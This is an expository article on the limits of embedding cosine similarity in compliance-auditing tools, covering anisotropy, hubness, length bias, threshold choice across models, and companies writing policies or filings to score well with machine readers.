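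If embeddings filled their space evenly, unrelated texts would score close to 0. Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, derives this for random vectors whose coordinates are independent and average zero. The positive and negative products of their coordinates mostly cancel, so the cosine typically differs from 0 by only about $1/\sqrt{m}$ for $m$ coordinates. *Policy Central* uses 1,024 numbers per text, so the typical deviation would be 1/32, or about 0.03, and two random vectors would almost never reach 0.2. Lopez Fune used only synthetic data, so the result is a benchmark, and many real models are far from it.

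The usual reason is anisotropy. Suppose a model gives a sentence about access rights the embedding (3, 1, 0) and a sentence about the office car park the embedding (3, 0, 1). Their cosine is

$$\frac{3 \times 3 + 1 \times 0 + 0 \times 1}{\sqrt{10} \times \sqrt{10}} = \frac{9}{10} = 0.9$$

If the model puts a 3 in the first place for every text, that number carries no information about either sentence, but the entire score comes from it. Without it, the embeddings are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their cosine is 0.

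The same arithmetic works for longer embeddings. If a part that all texts share makes up a fraction $c$ of each embedding's squared length, and $s$ is the cosine of what remains, then

$$\text{score} = c + (1 - c)\,s$$

In the example $c$ is 0.9, so no two texts could score below 0.8, even if the remaining parts pointed in opposite directions.

Researchers noticed the problem in language models well before compliance tools adopted embeddings. According to *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026), Ethayarajh found in 2019 that embeddings from BERT and GPT-2, two early language models, lay in a narrow cone, so even random sentences looked similar. In 2021 Timkey and van Schijndel showed that a few "rogue dimensions" with oversized values can dominate the cosine and hide what the rest of the embedding contains. They corrected for this by putting all the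 coordinates on a common scale.

### When a few directions spoil the ranking

If a few coordinates can dominate the cosine, another formula might compare embeddings better. Parupudi tested 19 formulas on 19 models, from small ones built to compare sentences to general language models with seven billion parameters. The seven datasets contain pairs of short texts that people had rated for similarity or labelled by whether they were paraphrases or whether one followed from the other. Each result is a rank correlation, which is 1 when the scores put the pairs in the same order as the human labels.

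In ten of the 19 models, the embeddings varied fairly evenly across many directions. In the other nine, which Parupudi calls crowded, much of the variation was in a few directions.

| Average rank correlation | Ten well-spread models | Nine crowded models |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.602 | 0.324 |
| Gain from the best alternative formula | 0.001 | 0.055 |
| Cosine after removing the ten dominant directions | 0.588 | 0.417 |

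On the well-spread models, no alternative to cosine gave a usable improvement. Several were cosine in another form and ranked the pairs in almost exactly the same order. On the crowded models, the best single formula gained 0.053 by comparing only the order of the coordinates, so a coordinate a thousand times larger than the others counts only as the largest. Formulas that add up absolute differences also did well, because they don't square the large values as cosine does.

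Parupudi proposes checking a model in advance by measuring the share of total variance in its single most variable coordinate. Any model above 1 per cent counts as crowded. GPT-2 is the most extreme, at 41 per cent, and its average cosine between two random sentences is 0.996. Across the 19 models, this share had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the gain from switching formulas. The linear correlation was 0.95, or 0.91 without GPT-2.

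To test whether the dominant directions caused the alternatives' advantage over cosine on the crowded models, Parupudi removed them. Removing one direction cut the advantage by 38 per cent, and removing ten cut it by 87 per cent. Removing ten random directions cut it by only 10 per cent, so the larger drop was not just an effect of removing any ten. Parupudi does not call this proof of cause, because the dominant directions may also contain other information. They evidently do in the well-spread models, where removing them made cosine slightly worse.

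Nine of the ten models trained for similarity had well-spread embeddings, so a compliance tool that uses one of those nine loses almost nothing by using cosine. The risk is greater for a developer who takes embeddings straight from a general language model to save a training step. It is better to measure the spread than to guess it from the training method, since E5-Mistral was trained for similarity but had crowded embeddings, and multilingual BERT had well-spread embeddings without that training.

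A model whose embeddings are well spread can still rank texts badly. Cosine reached an average of 0.857 on these models on one of the ordinary similarity datasets, but it reached only 0.236 on PAWS, whose paraphrase test uses pairs with scrambled word order. Good geometry therefore doesn't solve the problem of texts that share wording but differ in meaning. The datasets are also mostly English and contain short texts, so they don't show how the models would handle a fifty-page policy.

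### Why 0.6 has no fixed meaning

A model can rank texts well and still give unrelated ones high scores. Among the well-spread models, random pairs average 0.02 with all-MiniLM-L6 and 0.70 with E5-large. A score of 0.6 would be exceptionally high for a random pair with all-MiniLM-L6 but below average with E5-large. The mapper that Smimite describes labels requirements "intersect" if they score 0.50 or higher, a label the average random pair would get with E5-large.

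E5-large nevertheless passes Parupudi's check easily, with only 0.2 per cent of its variance in the top coordinate. Variance measures how much a coordinate changes from text to text, so a coordinate that is 3 for every text has zero variance. A constant coordinate like this raises all the scores without changing their order, because $c + (1 - c)s$ rises whenever $s$ does. An auditor therefore needs to know, separately, whether a few directions spoil a model's ranking and what scores the model gives unrelated texts.

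Contrastive training leaves the second question open. In the InfoNCE loss, adding the same amount to every similarity multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, which cancels. In the earlier example, similarities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 at a temperature of 0.1 gave a loss of 0.13. Similarities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 give the same loss at that temperature. So do 0.98, 0.96 and 0.93 at a temperature of 0.01, because the loss depends on the differences divided by the temperature. A model trained at a low temperature can therefore rank texts well while scoring both relevant and irrelevant ones in a narrow range near the top of the scale. Carvão and colleagues suspected that this kind of compression partly explained their 40 to 65 band.

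For some simpler models, even the order of the cosines can be arbitrary. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied linear models of the kind used to recommend films. Such a model has one embedding for each user and one for each film, and it predicts the user's interest in a film from the dot product of the two embeddings (the cosine before dividing by their lengths).

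Suppose two films have the embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their cosine is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so they look unrelated. A user at (2, 1) has a predicted interest of 2 + 1 = 3 in the first and 2 − 1 = 1 in the second. Now multiply the first coordinate of every film by 3, and divide the first coordinate of every user by 3. The films move to (3, 1) and (3, −1), and the user moves to (2/3, 1). The predictions are still 3 and 1, but the cosine between the films has become

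$$\frac{3 \times 3 + 1 \times (-1)}{\sqrt{10} \times \sqrt{10}} = \frac{8}{10} = 0.8$$

If the stretch is $k$ instead of 3, the cosine is $(k^2 - 1)/(k^2 + 1)$, which can take any value between −1 and 1. The model's predictions give no reason to prefer one value of $k$ over another.

The penalty that builders add to keep the numbers small determines whether training favors one stretch of the embeddings over others. If the penalty applies to the product of the two sets of embeddings, as in one common method, every stretch is equally good. Steck and colleagues work out an extreme case in which one such stretch gives every item a cosine of 0 with every other item. If the penalty applies to each set separately, the solution is unique apart from rotations, which don't affect cosines. Those cosines still may not measure similarity well, a question Steck and colleagues leave open. They also simulated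 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups, and found that different stretches of the same trained model produced very different patterns of similarity.

The proof doesn't directly apply to the text models in compliance tools. It assumes that a model is trained on dot products and its embeddings are compared by cosine afterwards, and it relies on a second set of embeddings to cancel the stretch. Many text models process both texts with the same network and use cosine in the loss, so a stretch would change the loss. Training on cosine is one of the remedies that Steck and colleagues recommend. They expect deep models to have similar or worse problems, because different layers may have different penalties, but they didn't test any. Their result is still a good reason to ask a vendor whether the tool compares texts with the same formula used to train the model.

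Even within one model, the same score may mean different things for different words. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) compared pairs of sentences that use the same word, in the same sense or a different one. For the most frequent words, people judged the sense to be the same in 54 per cent of pairs, but a cosine threshold of 0.8 on BERT's embeddings classed only 25 per cent as the same. That threshold was the best single one for the training data as a whole, but it was too strict for common words. The study covers single words in an old model, so it can't show how large the effect would be for a passage full of words like "access" and "review".

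### Texts that are close to everything

Some texts are among the nearest neighbours of many others, a property called hubness. If a tool lists the ten nearest neighbours of every text in a collection, each text appears in ten lists on average, but a hub may appear in hundreds, which leaves other texts in none. The relation can also be one-way, since a text that appears in a hundred other texts' lists can have at most ten of those texts in its own.

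Hubs tend to lie near the centre of the data, where they are moderately close to everything. In a compliance tool, a sentence such as "The company manages its systems securely and in line with applicable requirements" could rank near the top for dozens of controls without stating what any of them requires. It could also push a more specific passage out of the five that the auditor reads.

Ordinary text embeddings have hubs. Nielsen and Hansen (2023), in *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, measured them in four widely available models using the skewness of the neighbour counts, which rises as a few texts appear in more of the nearest-neighbour lists. The skewness ranged from 6.6 to 11.5 on newsgroup posts but was only about 2 on news articles and on questions from Yahoo Answers. The highest figure came from a version of all-mpnet-base, which Parupudi classes as well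 spread and which gives random pairs an average cosine of 0.016. A model can therefore give unrelated texts low scores and still have hubs.

Some of the largest hubs contained no words. The newsgroup collection had 268 blank posts, and in one of Nielsen and Hansen's own models, ten of them each appeared in the nearest-neighbour lists of more than 100 other posts. Another 252 appeared in no lists, presumably because the blank posts had nearly identical embeddings and each list had only ten places. A policy library with badly converted PDFs could easily contain blank chunks, which it makes sense to delete before running a search.

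In a large collection, a few hubs can make up most of the search results. *HypRAG* (2026) reports a test with 100,000 passages and 6,980 queries, each of which returned ten passages. In one version of an experimental search model, 97.45 per cent of the passages never appeared. At least 30 per cent had to be left out, since the queries returned only 69,800 results in total, but about 2,550 passages accounted for all of those results, appearing an average of 27 times each. This design was unusually bad, although the paper's comparison also describes severe hubness with a more conventional method.

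There is less evidence that generic policy language forms hubs. The closest comes from *A Greek Government Decisions Dataset for Public-Sector Analysis and Insight* (2025), in which Antoniou, Filandrianos and colleagues sorted embeddings of Greek administrative decisions into between 5 and 100 clusters and looked at the document nearest the centre of each. In the vast majority of clusters, that document contained boilerplate, the standard wording that officials reuse. This fits the idea that generic language sits in the middle. But they didn't count how often each document was among other documents' nearest neighbours. They also didn't measure how common boilerplate was away from the centres, and if nearly every decision contains some, the central ones would contain it anyway.

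Standard wording makes documents hard to tell apart. In *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025) searched 362 non-disclosure agreements for chunks of text that answered questions about particular agreements. More than 95 per cent of the retrieved chunks came from the wrong agreement. The team's legal experts suspect that boilerplate caused the errors, since such agreements differ in little more than names and dates. Adding a summary of about 150 characters to every chunk greatly reduced the errors. An auditor who searches the policies of several subsidiaries at once could similarly credit one subsidiary with another's access reviews.

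A hub isn't always a mistake. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) points out that researchers have put much effort into removing hubs and little into asking whether they are always a nuisance. For example, a clause stating that all the company's policies apply to contractors is relevant to many controls, and an auditor would want to see it, even though it isn't sufficient evidence for any of them.

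### Why long documents score higher

Max pooling also distorts scores according to document length. It gives each document the score of its highest-scoring chunk, so adding a chunk can raise the score but never lower it. A long document therefore has more chances of getting a high score by luck.

Suppose a company's policies contain nothing about access reviews, and their chunks score 0.45 against the control on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the highest score depends on the number of chunks as follows. The word counts assume 200-word chunks that overlap by 50 words.

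| Chunks | Approximate length | Expected highest score | Chance that the highest exceeds 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,550 words | 0.53 | 1% |
| 100 | 15,000 words | 0.58 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 150,000 words | 0.61 | 74% |

At a threshold of 0.6, a tool that checked for 100 missing controls would wrongly report about one as covered in the shortest document and about 74 in the longest. A large company could therefore appear to comply better than a small one simply because it has written more.

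Real chunks overlap, and neighbouring ones tend to share a subject, so 1,000 chunks provide fewer than 1,000 independent chances to pass by luck. The risk of a lucky pass also depends on how far the threshold is above the background mean. At 0.75, six standard deviations above that mean in this example, even the longest document would almost never pass by luck. Carvão and colleagues had about 20 chunks per policy on average, and left a comparison of max pooling with other methods to future work.

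Edy, Conti and Macé (2026), in *Working Notes on Late Interaction Dynamics*, found a similar effect in search models that keep a separate embedding for every token. These models match each query token to the most similar token in the passage and add up the similarities to get the score. If a model processes text only from left to right, adding words at the end can't lower the score. In a test on 56,718 passages, such a model tended to retrieve wrong passages that were much longer than the right ones. Models that process text in both directions were affected mainly by exceptionally long passages. A model with a single embedding per passage showed no significant bias towards length.

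Single embeddings can have the opposite bias. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) reports that a sentence containing the answer to a query scores higher alone than when it is followed by the rest of its document, because the extra text dilutes it. A compliance tool could have both problems at once, since surrounding text within a chunk would lower the score of a good clause, while extra chunks would raise the document's highest score.

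### Comparing a score with its background

One remedy is centring, which means subtracting the average embedding of a reference collection from every embedding before taking cosines. In the opening example, if the average is (3, 0, 0), centring leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the misleading cosine of 0.9 becomes 0. Centring also tends to weaken hubs, since they have many neighbours because they lie near the centre.

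The effect of centring depends on the reference collection used to compute the average. If the collection consists of general business documents, centring removes what business documents share. If it consists only of access policies, centring also removes much of the subject of access, and two passages on that subject may no longer look similar. That could be useful for finding differences between access policies, but the score of two unchanged texts can change when the reference collection does. An audit team that wants repeatable scores has to fix the average and keep it on file with the model.

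A team can also leave the embeddings alone and correct the scores. If unrelated texts score $b$ on average, the simplest correction is

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{score} - b}{1 - b}$$

To correct a similarity score for a component that all the embeddings share, an auditor can subtract the average score for unrelated texts, then divide by one minus that average. The correction is exact when every embedding contains the same proportion of the shared component. A score of 0.82 becomes 0.40 if unrelated texts average 0.70, and stays at about 0.82 if they average 0.02. The corrected score is easier to interpret, but 0.40 still doesn't mean that a policy meets 40 per cent of a requirement.

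Hubs can be corrected for by comparing a passage's score on one control with its scores on the others. Suppose the generic sentence about managing systems securely scores 0.70 against the access-review control and about 0.70 against forty others. A second passage scores 0.65 against the access-review control and about 0.30 against the rest. The second is the more specific match, although its raw score is lower. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) calls this family of corrections scaling and reports that it works better than centring when matching images with text. A compliance tool could apply it with little extra computation, because it already has the scores for every control.

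Such corrections help most where hubs are a serious problem. Nielsen and Hansen combined a method that evens out the coordinates with one that favours texts that are each other's neighbours. On the newsgroup posts, the combination reduced classification errors by 7 to 9 per cent for the four widely available models. For all-mpnet-base, the error rate fell from 29.5 to 27.2 per cent. On the two collections with few hubs, the combination made almost no difference.

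In *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024) show how to trace a score to its sources. They centre the embeddings and rotate them so that many coordinates correspond to recognisable subjects, then treat the cosine as a sum with one term per coordinate. For example, "ultraviolet" and "light" have a cosine of 0.485, of which 0.296 comes from a coordinate for words about the spectrum. Yamagiwa and colleagues also calculate how large a term could be by chance. A similar breakdown might show an auditor whether a score of 0.82 comes from access rights or from general legal language, but someone would first have to test the method on whole passages.

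To correct for length, the team has to compare the policy with unrelated text of the same length. For a policy with 100 chunks, it can draw 100 chunks from unrelated documents, record the highest score against the control, and repeat this many times. With the figures in the table above, the highest score would exceed 0.6 in about 13 per cent of draws, so a policy score of 0.6 would be unremarkable, while a score of 0.82 would be far outside the range.

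The z-scores that Carvão and colleagues computed are a related correction. A z-score is the number of standard deviations between a score and the average. But their average comes from other AI policies, so a high z-score means that a law stresses a subject more than other policies do. If all 91 policies neglected whistleblowers, some would still score above average.

Unrelated text is also easy to outscore. A policy that requires access reviews once a year would score far above passages about car parks and backups, and so would one that only promises to manage access with care. A harder test uses policies like these two as the background, each on the right subject but missing something the control requires. If they also score about 0.82, the recruitment company's score is no evidence that its policy requires more than they do.

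## How much the result depends on the model and the threshold

Two auditors who run the same embedding model on the same files should get the same similarity scores. In *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the search step of systems that retrieve text for an LLM and found that it could be perfectly repeatable from run to run. Results varied most with the choice of embedding model and the addition of new documents. The best argument for similarity scores is that they are repeatable, but this assumes that everyone uses the same model.

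Suppose a second auditor uses a different embedding model. The two models might give the same raw scores, give different scores but rank the passages in the same order, or give the same pass or fail result for each control at a given threshold. They can agree in one of these ways but not another, as the invented scores below show for the access-review control.

| Passage | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
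| "The owner reviews access every quarter and removes unneeded rights" | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| "We manage access with care" | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| "We test our backups every year" | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| "Visitors may use the office car park" | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Both models rank the passages in the same order, so an auditor using either one to find text would read the same passage first. But at a threshold of 0.85, where CISO Assistant's mapper starts to label requirements "equal", an auditor using the first model would report that the policy covers the control, while one using the second would report a gap.

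A threshold of 0.85 gives a wrong result with both models. With Model B, a policy that states the requirement fails, while with Model A, a policy that contained only the vague sentence about care would pass. Thresholds of 0.90 for Model A and 0.70 for Model B would give the correct result for both policies. Differences this large are realistic because anisotropy and training give some models a much higher background score than others.

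### Whether different models find the same passages

Real models also rank the same passages differently. Wang and colleagues ran 100 queries on 5,000 passages from MS MARCO, a standard collection for testing search, and compared the top 50 results from three models. BGE and E5, two widely used embedding models, shared 54 per cent of their results. Each shared less with the third, a Qwen model (45 and 43 per cent), but that was a base language model, so BGE and E5 are the fairer comparison. Even the passages that two models both retrieved were in quite different orders, with rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.38.

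Two random lists of 50 would share about half a passage, so an overlap of 27 is far above chance. Many of the 50 are also probably filler, and it matters little if two models rank filler differently. But the models also disagree near the top of the lists. Agreement between BGE and E5 was 0.57 on a measure that gives more weight to the top results, hardly more than the plain overlap.

Shorter lists are closer to what an auditor would read. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2024) compared the top ten results of 19 models on five collections. It used Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of results that appear in both lists by the number that appear in at least one. Most pairs of models scored below 0.5, so they shared fewer than seven of their ten results. The overlap was lower on the larger collections. On one with 171,000 documents, OpenAI's larger embedding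 model and the open model that generally resembled it most scored only 0.18, which is about three shared results out of ten.

These figures average only 25 queries per collection, and the models are now old. Newer models would probably agree more when searching a company's 300 chunks of policy, especially about a clause that repeats the control's wording. Their results are more likely to differ lower in the list, where an exception in the procurement policy could easily appear. *From Topology to Retrieval* (2025) also notes that how easily a search retrieves a given document varies with the embedding model, even for the same queries.

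### One threshold and five models

Forsell and Erlandsson Hollgren (2025) tested this more directly on compliance text in their Chalmers University of Technology master's thesis, *Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models for Automation of Compliance Tracing*. They matched passages of ISO 21434, a car cybersecurity standard, with UN Regulation No. 155 on the same subject. Domain experts had labelled the true matches, and the reported percentages imply that there were 158 among 1,547 possible pairs.

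The thesis compares two general-purpose embedding models (BGE-M3 and Instructor-XL), LegalBERT, and two versions of the language model BERT that Forsell and Erlandsson Hollgren trained further on the documents. They rescaled each model's scores so that its lowest became 0 and its highest became 1. With the scores on the same scale, a common threshold might seem workable.

| Model | Pairs that pass 0.85 | True pairs among them | True pairs in the top six for each passage |
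|---|---|---|---|
| Instructor-XL | 13 | 4 (2.5%) | 105 (66.5%) |
| BGE-M3 | 51 | 14 (8.9%) | 104 (65.8%) |
| BERT, trained on the standard | 136 | 15 (9.5%) | 45 (28.5%) |
| BERT, trained on both documents | 265 | 35 (22.2%) | 57 (36.1%) |
| LegalBERT | 901 | 121 (76.6%) | 95 (60.1%) |

With a threshold of 0.85, a tool would report from 13 to 901 matches between the same two documents, depending on the model. LegalBERT finds the most true pairs only because it matches more than half of all pairs. Of the pairs it matches, 13 per cent are true, compared with 10 per cent of all pairs.

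The last column, which uses only the order of the scores, looks much steadier for three of the models. But each passage had only 17 candidates, so picking six at random would find about 35 per cent of the true pairs. The two retrained BERT models do barely better than that, if at all. Forsell and Erlandsson Hollgren had trained them to fill in missing words, not to compare texts. Models with similar totals may also have found different pairs. Instructor-XL found 105 and BGE-M3 found 104, but they could have as few as 51 in common.

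Forsell and Erlandsson Hollgren also converted the scores to z-scores, using each model's own average. At a threshold of one standard deviation above that average, Instructor-XL passed 258 pairs and BGE-M3 passed 236, and each found about 30 per cent of the true pairs. The same threshold therefore gave roughly similar results for these two models. LegalBERT passed no pairs, because its highest score was less than one standard deviation above its average.

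### Why similar geometry doesn't make a threshold portable

Some evidence suggests that models built separately learn to arrange texts similarly. Caspari and colleagues also compared the embeddings directly, using a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA measures how closely one model's similarities between all the texts in a collection match another model's. A score of 1 means the two arrangements are equivalent. Most of the 19 models were highly similar by this measure, including many from different developers.

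This is a good reason to think that embedding models pick up something real about texts, rather than the quirks of one training run. But search results can still overlap little, because CKA compares how two models arrange a whole collection, while a search returns only the nearest few texts. Two models can arrange the collection in much the same way overall and still differ on which texts are closest to a query.

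A high CKA between two models is also weak evidence that they can share a threshold. CKA first subtracts each model's average embedding, which removes whatever all the embeddings have in common. If two models differ only in that one adds an extra coordinate with the same large value to every embedding, their CKA is exactly 1, but they can give the same texts very different cosines. An auditor could work out a conversion between two such models by scoring the same texts with both. With real models the conversion would be approximate, and a small error is enough to change the result for any policy that scores close to the threshold.

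### What a leaderboard rank tells an auditor

Buyers often choose an embedding model by its rank on the MTEB leaderboard, as Carvão and colleagues did. The leaderboard's main score is an average over many kinds of task, so models with different strengths can have the same score. When Caspari and colleagues compared embedding models, Cohere's had an MTEB average of 64.47, within a quarter of a point of four others in the study, including OpenAI's larger model. But the Jaccard similarity between its top-ten results and those of any other model never exceeded 0.51.

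Models that look equally good on a leaderboard can also perform differently on specialised text. *A Systematic Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Language Models for Space Operations* (2026) tested eight models from MTEB's multilingual successor. Only one was as consistent as BM25, an older method that matches shared words, and two did clearly worse than the rest. But the test favoured BM25, because a passage could count as relevant only if BM25 had ranked it in its top 100. Embedding models got no credit for finding good passages whose different wording kept them out of that top 100.

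The Chalmers thesis has better evidence for compliance text because experts chose the true pairs. It uses several ways of preparing the text, and the order of the models changes with each one. The table shows the share of true pairs that each model ranked in the top six.

| Model | Text as written | Common words removed | Definitions added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructor-XL | 66.5% | 68.4% | 57.0% |
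| BGE-M3 | 65.8% | 57.0% | 64.6% |
| LegalBERT | 60.1% | 33.5% | 29.1% |
| BERT, trained on both documents | 36.1% | 51.9% | 59.5% |
| BERT, trained on the standard | 28.5% | 36.7% | 39.9% |

LegalBERT looks like a reasonable choice for the text as written, but it does worse than random selection when glossary definitions are added. The BERT model trained on both documents improves with the definitions and overtakes Instructor-XL. The table covers only one pair of documents, so it doesn't show which model is best for compliance work in general. The results suggest that an audit team should test models on a sample of its own requirements, prepared exactly as the tool will prepare them, rather than rely on the word "legal" in a model's name.

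A model's leaderboard rank doesn't help in choosing a threshold, because search tests measure only the order of its results. In the invented example, Model A's scores equal Model B's divided by three, plus two-thirds. A developer who rescaled Model B's scores this way would get identical search results and the same rank, but the policy would now pass at 0.85.

### What lies just below the threshold

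Even with one model, the number of findings can depend heavily on the threshold. Brackin (2026) measured this in *Privacy Washing* while looking for privacy policies that contradict themselves. For example, the software company Notion promised not to disclose user information to advertise third-party products through its services, but its policy also said that it disclosed online identifiers to third parties through advertising services.

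Brackin's software uses LLMs to split each policy into short statements and label them as commitments or practices. It pairs commitments with practices and discards pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.5. A smaller model trained to detect contradictions then checks the remaining pairs, and three LLMs vote on each pair it flags. Brackin ran this on the 2026 policies of 123 companies and the 2015 policies of 115, then calculated how a higher threshold would have changed the results.

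| Threshold | Contradictions, 2026 policies | Companies | Contradictions, 2015 policies | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 32 | 15 | 79 | 42 |
| 0.55 | 19 | 12 | 53 | 28 |
| 0.60 | 8 | 6 | 35 | 22 |
| 0.65 | 4 | 4 | 19 | 11 |
| 0.70 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 |

Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.60 would remove three-quarters of the contradictions in the newer policies and more than half of those in the older ones. Brackin points out that most of the pairs the LLMs judged had low similarity scores too, so this loss doesn't show that contradictions are especially likely to score low. In the newer policies, 41 per cent of the contradictions scored between 0.50 and 0.55, compared with 43 per cent of all the judged pairs. The chance that a judged pair was a contradiction hardly changed with its score in the newer policies and rose somewhat with it in the older ones.

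In this first run, the LLMs judged only pairs that scored at least 0.5. For eighteen of the 2026 companies, every flagged pair scored below that threshold, so the study reported no contradictions for them even though none of their pairs had been checked. Seven months later, Brackin repeated the study with different LLMs and sent every flagged pair to the judges, whatever its score.

| Policies | Confirmed below 0.5 | Confirmed at 0.5 or above |
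|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 27 of 486 (5.6%) | 29 of 348 (8.3%) |
| 2015 | 97 of 755 (12.8%) | 58 of 422 (13.7%) |

Neither difference is statistically significant. In the older policies, 63 per cent of the contradictions were below the old threshold. Removing it raised the share of companies with at least one contradiction from 13 to 20 per cent for the newer policies, and from 28 to 43 per cent for the older ones. (A later check of the labels lowered the older policies' figures to 25 and 41 per cent.)

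Among pairs the contradiction detector had already flagged, a similarity threshold of 0.5 did little to separate real contradictions from false alarms, and it hid many of both. This doesn't show that similarity is useless as a first filter, because the detector had flagged all the pairs before the threshold was applied. Brackin had picked 0.5 after a preliminary look at the same policies. Nobody has checked the LLMs' verdicts against those of legal experts, and if the LLMs are often wrong, the counts above and below the threshold could both change. Brackin works for a company called Varitas and declares a commercial interest in analysing privacy policies.

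### Changes that nobody announces

A score can also change when the company's policies haven't. In the Chalmers thesis, adding definitions from a glossary raised the number of pairs that passed 0.85 with BGE-M3 from 51 to 655, but the share of true pairs that the model ranked in the top six barely changed. A coverage dashboard with that threshold would look far better, while someone using the tool for search might notice no difference. Possibly the same definitions appeared in many passages and made them look more alike.

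Replacing the embedding model can have a similar effect. If a provider retires a model, the tool's vendor has to embed every policy and control again and choose a new threshold. If the vendor kept the old threshold of 0.85, moving from Model A to Model B would change the access-review control from covered to missing. It would be worse to embed only new documents with the new model and keep the old embeddings. If both models produce lists of the same length, the software will compute a cosine between them without raising an error, even though the result is meaningless.

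Leftover data can also distort results. Brackin found that 30 pairs in the first run came from a cache created before another filter was added. Without them, the number of companies with a contradiction for 2026 falls from 15 to 12, and Google has one contradiction instead of four.

The result also depends on chunk size. An early version of Brackin's software compared whole sections, half of which were longer than 97 words, and wrongly treated some restated promises as contradictions. Splitting the sections into statements of roughly 10 to 30 words removed these errors in the cases Brackin examined, though Brackin didn't measure how often they had occurred.

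Adding documents to a collection doesn't change the plain cosine similarity between two existing texts, but it can push a passage out of the list that a reviewer reads. When Wang and colleagues added 1,980 documents to a collection of 7,920, about a fifth of the original top 50 results dropped out, and the rest stayed in the same order. The new documents made up a fifth of the enlarged collection, so one would expect roughly this loss if they were as relevant as the old ones. The search was working properly, but an auditor who reads only the top five passages could miss one that last year's auditor read.

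### Reporting several models and thresholds

Wang and colleagues urge researchers to name the embedding model they used and call for better ways of checking whether findings hold with other models. An audit team reporting a coverage figure could likewise record the embedding model and its version, the chunk size, any text added to the chunks, the threshold and the version of each policy. Without these details, a second auditor who gets a different figure can't tell whether the policy or the tool changed.

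To compare models, it is better to set each one's threshold on pairs that experts have labelled, so that every model makes about the same number of false matches. In the Chalmers data, BGE-M3 at 0.75 and Instructor-XL at 0.65 both reject about 87 per cent of the false pairs, and they find 29 and 27 per cent of the true ones respectively. A shared threshold would make a poor comparison, because at 0.75 BGE-M3 would pass 229 pairs and Instructor-XL only 59. LegalBERT rejects only 53 per cent of the false pairs even at 0.90, so the team might reasonably leave it out.

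The team can then raise and lower each threshold slightly and see which controls switch between pass and fail. If a control passes with every model and at every nearby threshold, its result doesn't depend on an arbitrary setting. The reviewer should start with the controls that pass with only some of these models and thresholds.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they tend to do badly on the same texts. *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers* (2026) compared the tenth of queries on which each model did worst. Among general-purpose embedding models and their close relatives, these sets had a Jaccard similarity of about 0.5, so two models shared around two-thirds of their hardest queries. If their failures were unrelated, they would share one in ten. Caspari and colleagues found that bge-large, UAE-Large and mxbai-embed-large had almost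 identical embeddings, so using all three would provide little more evidence than using one. Adding a word-based method such as BM25 would probably give a more independent check.

The report should also list results for individual controls, because these can change a lot while the total stays about the same. At the 0.5 threshold, Brackin's two runs on the 2026 policies found contradictions for 12.2 and 13.0 per cent of companies. Yet only nine of the 15 companies with a contradiction in the first run had a confirmed one in the second, even with the threshold removed. The second run changed the LLMs rather than the embedding model, but a coverage percentage could be just as misleading. If the recruitment company covers 50 of its 100 controls under each of two embedding models, the auditor still has to check whether they are the same 50.

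## Documents written to score well

If the recruitment company copies the access-review control into its policy word for word, the copy has the same embedding as the original and scores 1, whether the company reviews access every quarter or never has. In a real document, the copied sentence shares its chunk with other text, which lowers the score somewhat, but with max pooling one such chunk is enough to count the control as covered. A company that pasted a whole standard into an appendix could get close to full coverage. So could a company that honestly listed every control, each followed by "not yet in place", because a few words of negation often change an embedding very little.

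Copying a control is often honest. The US Department of Education restates NIST's controls in its own access-control standard, which makes an assessor's job easier. A company that already does the reviews might likewise change "checking who's on the list" to "access review" so that its policy matches the standard. Padding, by contrast, repeats the standard's vocabulary without committing the company to anything ("we recognise the importance of timely access reviews"). A careful reader can spot padding, but will find it much harder to spot a policy that states the requirement correctly and was written only to score well, because its text may be identical to an honest company's.

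Language models make it easy to write documents that score well. Saha and Shukla's PACE recommends policy changes that can help a company close a real gap. But the company can also paste in the new wording and rerun the tool, and its coverage will probably rise before anyone has done what the policy now requires, such as reviewing accounts. An honest but busy compliance manager who treats the coverage figure as the goal would do the same.

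### Companies that write for machine readers

The best evidence that companies adapt their writing to software comes from reports to investors. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) studied the annual and quarterly reports that US companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. They counted a download as automated if it came from an internet address that fetched more than 50 companies' filings in a day. Automated downloads rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, according to NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

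Some of the adaptation was harmless. Companies that expected more machine downloads published filings that software could process more easily, such as by making tables easier to separate from text. In their 2020 summary, Cao, Jiang and colleagues put the effect at 0.24 standard deviations of readability for each standard deviation of expected machine downloads. Other downloads had no meaningful relation to readability. Easier processing may also encourage companies to say more. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Blankespoor in which companies disclosed more detail after a new rule made their filings easier to process.

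Companies also changed their choice of words. In 2011 Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that are negative in a financial context, and trading software soon used it. After that, companies with many expected machine readers cut their use of the listed words more than other companies did. They did not similarly cut their use of the negative words in an older Harvard dictionary, which suggests they were responding to the new list rather than having less bad news.

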